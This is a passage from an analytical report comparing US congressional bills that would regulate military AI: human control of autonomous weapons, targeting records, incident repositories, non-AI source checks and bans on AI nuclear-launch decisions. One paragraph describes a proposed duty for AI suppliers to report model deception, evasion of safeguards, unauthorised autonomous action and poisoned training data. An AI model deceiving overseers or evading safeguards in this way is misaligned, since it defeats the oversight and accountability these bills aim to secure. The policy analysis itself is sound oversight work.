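None of the four bills expressly gives the inspector general or GAO a right to see the records. This may matter less than the missing retention periods, because the inspector general already has broad access to the department's files, and no auditor can review a file that a unit has deleted.

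### What the bills mean by human control

Coons and Reed try to clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Directive 3000.09 leaves undefined. Their bill classes a weapon as Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and as Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. It does not specify a particular kind of human judgment for either level. Coons and Reed (2026) write in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a two-page public summary, that the system scales human oversight to the risk, but the bill puts weapons at both levels through the same review. A programme office could classify a drone as Level 2 and still not know whether an operator had to approve each target.

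Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to exercise "informed human agency". A commander or operator must be able to understand the situation in which the weapon is operating, stop it from using force and ensure it follows the law. The duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". This limit is realistic for a missile that nobody can call back because it has no data link, but it also means that engineers who leave out the data link help determine how much control the law requires.

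Schiff's bill is the clearest about who answers for a mistake. It gives that responsibility to a designated commander, defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For a drone over Iran, this could be the admiral in charge of Central Command, who could not have looked closely at some 340 targets a day. The bill allows one commander to answer for a whole class of engagements, which makes the rule workable, but that commander might never have seen the target that was hit by mistake.

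Gillibrand's bill addresses software such as the Maven Smart System most directly, because it expressly covers AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. Before forces used such software on a real mission, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested it, documented its known failures and set up logging. The person accountable for using it would need access to the basis for its recommendations, as far as technically feasible, and the practical ability to stop using it.

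It is less clear whether the other bills cover this software. Kelly's bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" but does not define the term, so it could include Maven and perhaps a translation program too. Coons and Reed also cover AI capabilities but exempt autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. Schiff's bill has a similar exemption.

Patriot shows how the exemptions for defensive weapons differ. Under the present directive, a supervised battery can skip senior review but must still go through realistic testing. The Coons-Reed bill would exempt it from the new policy and therefore from the new testing rules. The directive would still apply, but the department can rewrite it. Schiff's bill exempts urgent defences only if death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable, and its testing rules have no such exemption. Patriot batteries killed three airmen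 in 2003, so it would be hard to argue that one near friendly aircraft posed no foreseeable danger to people.

### The duty to keep targeting records

Arms Control Today reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee had included rules on autonomous weapons in its version of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). One section has the same heading as the main section of the Coons-Reed bill, and another concerns human oversight of the use of force. The committee also proposed requiring records of target-selection data and logic, and creating a repository for incidents. Kelly's bill contains detailed versions of both proposals.

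Kelly's version would require a system to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". For the strike on the fuel tanker, the selection data would include the drone video and the old radar image, and the operator's actions would include opening the image and asking for another pass.

"Decision logic" is harder to interpret because a neural network, unlike Patriot, has no written rule to print out. The most practical way to comply would be to keep everything an investigator needs to run the model again. A programme office might prefer a less demanding reading and store only a version number and an alert threshold.

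Kelly's bill requires records good enough for a reviewer to determine afterwards whether the system complied with the requirement for ultimate human responsibility. That requirement depends on whether people could understand and control the weapon, which a reviewer could hardly judge without knowing what was on the screen. The record-keeping duty therefore arguably covers the display as well as the operator's clicks. Congress could avoid the argument by naming the display in the text.

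To comply, a programme office would have to put a recorder on the drone and build most of the strike record set out earlier, including shared strike numbers, an archive of model versions, screen logs and a way for reviewers to open the files.

The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable", so the office could leave out data that a small missile cannot send. Recording that decision too would be sensible, because otherwise an investigator could not tell whether the data was impossible to send or was left out for convenience.

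The word "operator" in Kelly's bill leaves a possible gap. A programme could follow the bill's wording by logging only its operators, but its records, like the tapes from the Vincennes, could then miss what the commander had called up. Schiff's version also covers the designated commander, but an intelligence analyst who maintains the target list months before a strike might count as neither an operator nor a commander.

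The strike on the school in Minab also shows why the retention period matters. The analyst's reported note about the site was almost seven years old when the missiles hit, so if a rule had let staff delete targeting records after five years, they could have deleted the best evidence of the error. It would be safer to keep an entry's history for as long as the site stays on a target list, and for several years after any strike on it. The full drone video could be deleted sooner if no one had reported harm.

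### What an incident repository would collect

While a strike record helps to explain one event, a repository would let the department compare events and notice, for example, that three units had seen the same software mistake tankers for launchers. Kelly's bill would require reports of malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and failures in how people and machines work together. It also covers cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

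That last category is valuable because it includes mistakes that people caught, but it could produce a great many reports. Suppose AI had recommended all 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, and reviewers had rejected 7.5 per cent of its recommendations, as in the earlier worked example. They would have rejected about 1,050 other targets in 38 days. Some of those would have been good recommendations that an officer turned down for other reasons, so someone would have to separate them from the AI's mistakes. Software could fill in the time, place and model version from the run-time log, leaving the operator to add a sentence on what went wrong.

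The number of reports would mean little without the number of recommendations. If one unit reported 20 errors in 200 recommendations and another reported 30 in 3,000, the second unit would have more errors but a much lower error rate. A rise in reports might also mean that people had become more willing to report errors.

Kelly wants the department to model the repository on aviation safety reporting. In the best-known American system, pilots send reports to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes identifying details. A Pentagon repository would lack that separation, because the Secretary of Defense would run it. Kelly's bill does require a way for operators to report concerns about reliability and interfaces without fear of reprisal. Schiff would put the repository under the director of operational testing. The director is more independent of the armed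 services, but the director's office has lost much of its staff.

The long-standing problems with Mode 4 showed that collecting incident reports does not ensure that anyone fixes the cause. Kelly's bill would require analysts to look for trends and share appropriate findings, and the department would brief Congress twice a year on corrective action. The bill would be stronger if it required a named official to respond to each serious finding by a set date.

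Gillibrand's bill would also require suppliers to report problems such as stolen models or poisoned training data within 72 hours, and newly discovered vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. Senate Bill 4784 has a similar 72-hour rule for acute risks to national security. It would apply to companies that have or are seeking AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they or the developer of the model they use have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. These companies would also have to tell the department about deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

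A supplier that cannot see its model operating on classified networks may never learn of the most relevant incidents, and so cannot report them. Both texts partly address this by requiring the secretary to notify Congress of incidents that the department discovers itself. But these rules mainly cover theft, sabotage and dangerous behaviour. If a model mislabels a tanker by mistake, the supplier might not have to report it, even though an incident repository should record such errors.

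### Checking AI targets against a non-AI source

Another section of the committee's bill, "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs", would require staff to check AI-generated targets against a source that did not come from AI. The requirement would last five years. It addresses a weakness in approval by a single person, who may have nothing to compare with the software's answer.

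The benefit of a second source depends on whether it is independent of the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 target recommendations are wrong, and the second source confirms 95 per cent of the correct ones. If it also confirms 30 of the wrong ones, 885 pass and 3.4 per cent of them are wrong. If it shares most of the software's mistakes and confirms 90 of the wrong ones, 945 pass and 9.5 per cent are wrong, which is hardly better than the original 10 per cent.

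It would also be hard to decide what counts as a non-AI source. A photograph is not AI output, but software may have selected it from thousands and drawn a box around a building in it. An intercepted phone call comes from a person, but a language model may have translated it. Staff could apply the rule only if each piece of intelligence carried a record of its origin and of any AI that had processed it. The rule would therefore require its own audit trail, covering intelligence that reached the headquarters long before anyone proposed a strike.

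A human source can also be wrong. If AI had nominated the school in Minab, an officer could have checked the nomination against the old database entry, which people had written. The entry would have identified the site as a naval facility, and the target would have passed the check. If people had put the school on the list without AI, the rule would not have applied. A limit on the age of the confirming source would have been more useful in this case, as would a requirement to look for evidence against the target, such as a public map that showed a school.

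At ten minutes per target, the extra check would take 57 hours of work for 342 targets a day, or about seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that for buildings, but a launcher that stays in place for ten minutes might be gone before the analyst finished. The rule would probably need an exception for urgent targets, with a record of each use.

The five-year limit has some logic because, by the early 2030s, AI may be more accurate than the sources staff use to check it, and few sources may remain that don't involve AI. Congress could make a better decision on renewal if the department logged how often the second source disagreed with the AI and which of the two was right.

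### The ban on AI nuclear-launch decisions

Three of the four bills would restrict AI in nuclear decisions. The existing commitment to keep a human in the loop is only a policy, which a later administration could withdraw.

The bills would restrict different uses of AI. The Coons and Reed bill would prohibit using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", but AI could still analyse an apparent attack and recommend a response if a person made the decision. Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets and from executing a launch or detonation. Schiff's bill would keep a human in the chain for actions critical to carrying out the President's decisions and also for those critical to informing them. It would therefore cover the stage at which a false warning could mislead a President who still had full control of the decision.

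Schiff's exemptions may weaken this clause. His prohibitions do not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons, which could include a warning system. If so, the clause might not cover the software most likely to inform the President. A short exception for nuclear decisions would fix the problem.

A ban on AI launch decisions is easier to defend than a general ban on autonomous weapons because it takes away very little that commanders want. Compliance would still be difficult to check. An official might approve a response within minutes because software had presented an attack as certain. A reviewer would need the same kind of decision record as for an ordinary strike to find out whether the official had really decided, but would have to work under much greater secrecy.

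### Speed, secrecy and definitions

The most common objection is that new rules would slow the United States down while its rivals move ahead. Coons and Reed agree that failing to field AI quickly could deprive the country of a decisive advantage, but they write that rigorous oversight "is not a brake on adoption". They argue that forces will adopt AI more confidently if they trust it. Confidence can also be misplaced, as it was among the Patriot crews, but troops who have seen a weapon hit their own side may well refuse to use it.

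The bills' rules for updates will determine whether they would cause delay. Kelly would require new tests after any "significant" software update or change in the operating environment. If 50 units produced 1,300 versions of a drone's software in a year and one in 20 was significant, the testing office would have to do 65 retests for that drone alone. Coons and Reed would make updates much easier by making a review valid for three years and extending it to any "substantially similar variant". However, a variant that counts as reviewed could in turn cover the next one, so after 30 small changes the drone might have little in common with the version officials examined.

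Gillibrand's ban would cause the longest delays. The department would need a joint resolution naming the system and its authorised missions before it could field an autonomous weapon outside the exceptions. The bill limits committee consideration to 20 days and Senate debate to ten hours, but both chambers would still have to vote. This process could suit a major new aircraft, which takes years to develop, but it would work poorly for a drone that troops need to adapt to a new form of jamming within a month. Its advantage is that elected representatives would have to take a public position on each such weapon.

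The other practical objection is secrecy, which the sponsors have mostly addressed by giving details only to Congress. Kelly's briefings on incidents would be classified, and Gillibrand would put the case for a new weapon in a classified annex. Kelly would also require public testing standards, unclassified as far as practicable. A published standard could show how many mistakes the department tolerates without revealing how a particular weapon performed. Gillibrand's joint resolutions are harder to reconcile with secrecy, because each would have to specify a weapon's missions.

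Senator Rounds's worry about outdated policy applies even more to a statute, which may define the technology badly and then be hard to change. Schiff's bill, for example, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself, whereas the directive counts only weapons that can both select and engage them. Under the bill's definition, an armed drone that only highlights vehicles for its operator might count as autonomous. The bill's exemption for urgent defences also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" on a separate line. Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but the sentence can be read as exempting the drones themselves.

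His rule on lost communications would have a larger effect. It would bar an uncrewed weapon that lost its data link from choosing and attacking targets that an operator had not already selected. This would restore and extend a protection that the department dropped from the directive in 2023. It would also rule out one of the main military uses of autonomy, which is to keep fighting when communications are jammed.

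To allow for improvements in technology, the Coons and Reed bill would let the secretary exempt a weapon that no one continuously monitors if a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The department would notify the defence committees and could go ahead if none objected within 30 days. Comparing error rates is sensible, but it requires good records of both kinds of weapon, and the bill does not expressly require the department to log engagements. Courts may also strike down the committee veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that Congress cannot block executive action without passing a law.

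Outside groups wanted Congress to act through the annual defence bill. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards in the 2027 act. The annual bill is the obvious choice because Congress almost always passes it, whereas most separate bills never receive a vote. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor, and Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between them.

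### The negotiated defence bill

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that drew on the House version and their own. It is unconfirmed whether that text keeps the Senate committee's provisions on human oversight, targeting records, the incident repository or non-AI sources, or the House committee's measure on guidelines for targeting software.

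The parts on procurement and research contain some related measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also dated 8 December, has a section on the testing office that includes the "availability of annual reports". The department had taken these reports off its website. The bill also keeps the section on operational autonomy for uncrewed surface vessels from the House version listed on the legislative website Bill Sponsor.

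Another section creates a "test and evaluation repository". The House Armed Services Committee described the House version as a central list of places where the department and its partners can test weapons, such as federal, university and private facilities. Unlike the proposed incident repository, it would not record past incidents, such as a drone misidentifying a truck.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had placed most of its AI rules much later in its bill, alongside cyber security provisions. Its summary also mentions permission for a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. That permission could cover the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, but whether the negotiated text grants it is also unconfirmed.

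The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported on 9 December that the compromise includes a military pay rise and $60 billion for ships, but no limits on the war with Iran. The word "final" appears in the headline, but Cole wrote the same day about competing House and Senate versions. Any AI rules in the text would become law only if both chambers passed the same bill and the President signed it or Congress overrode a veto.
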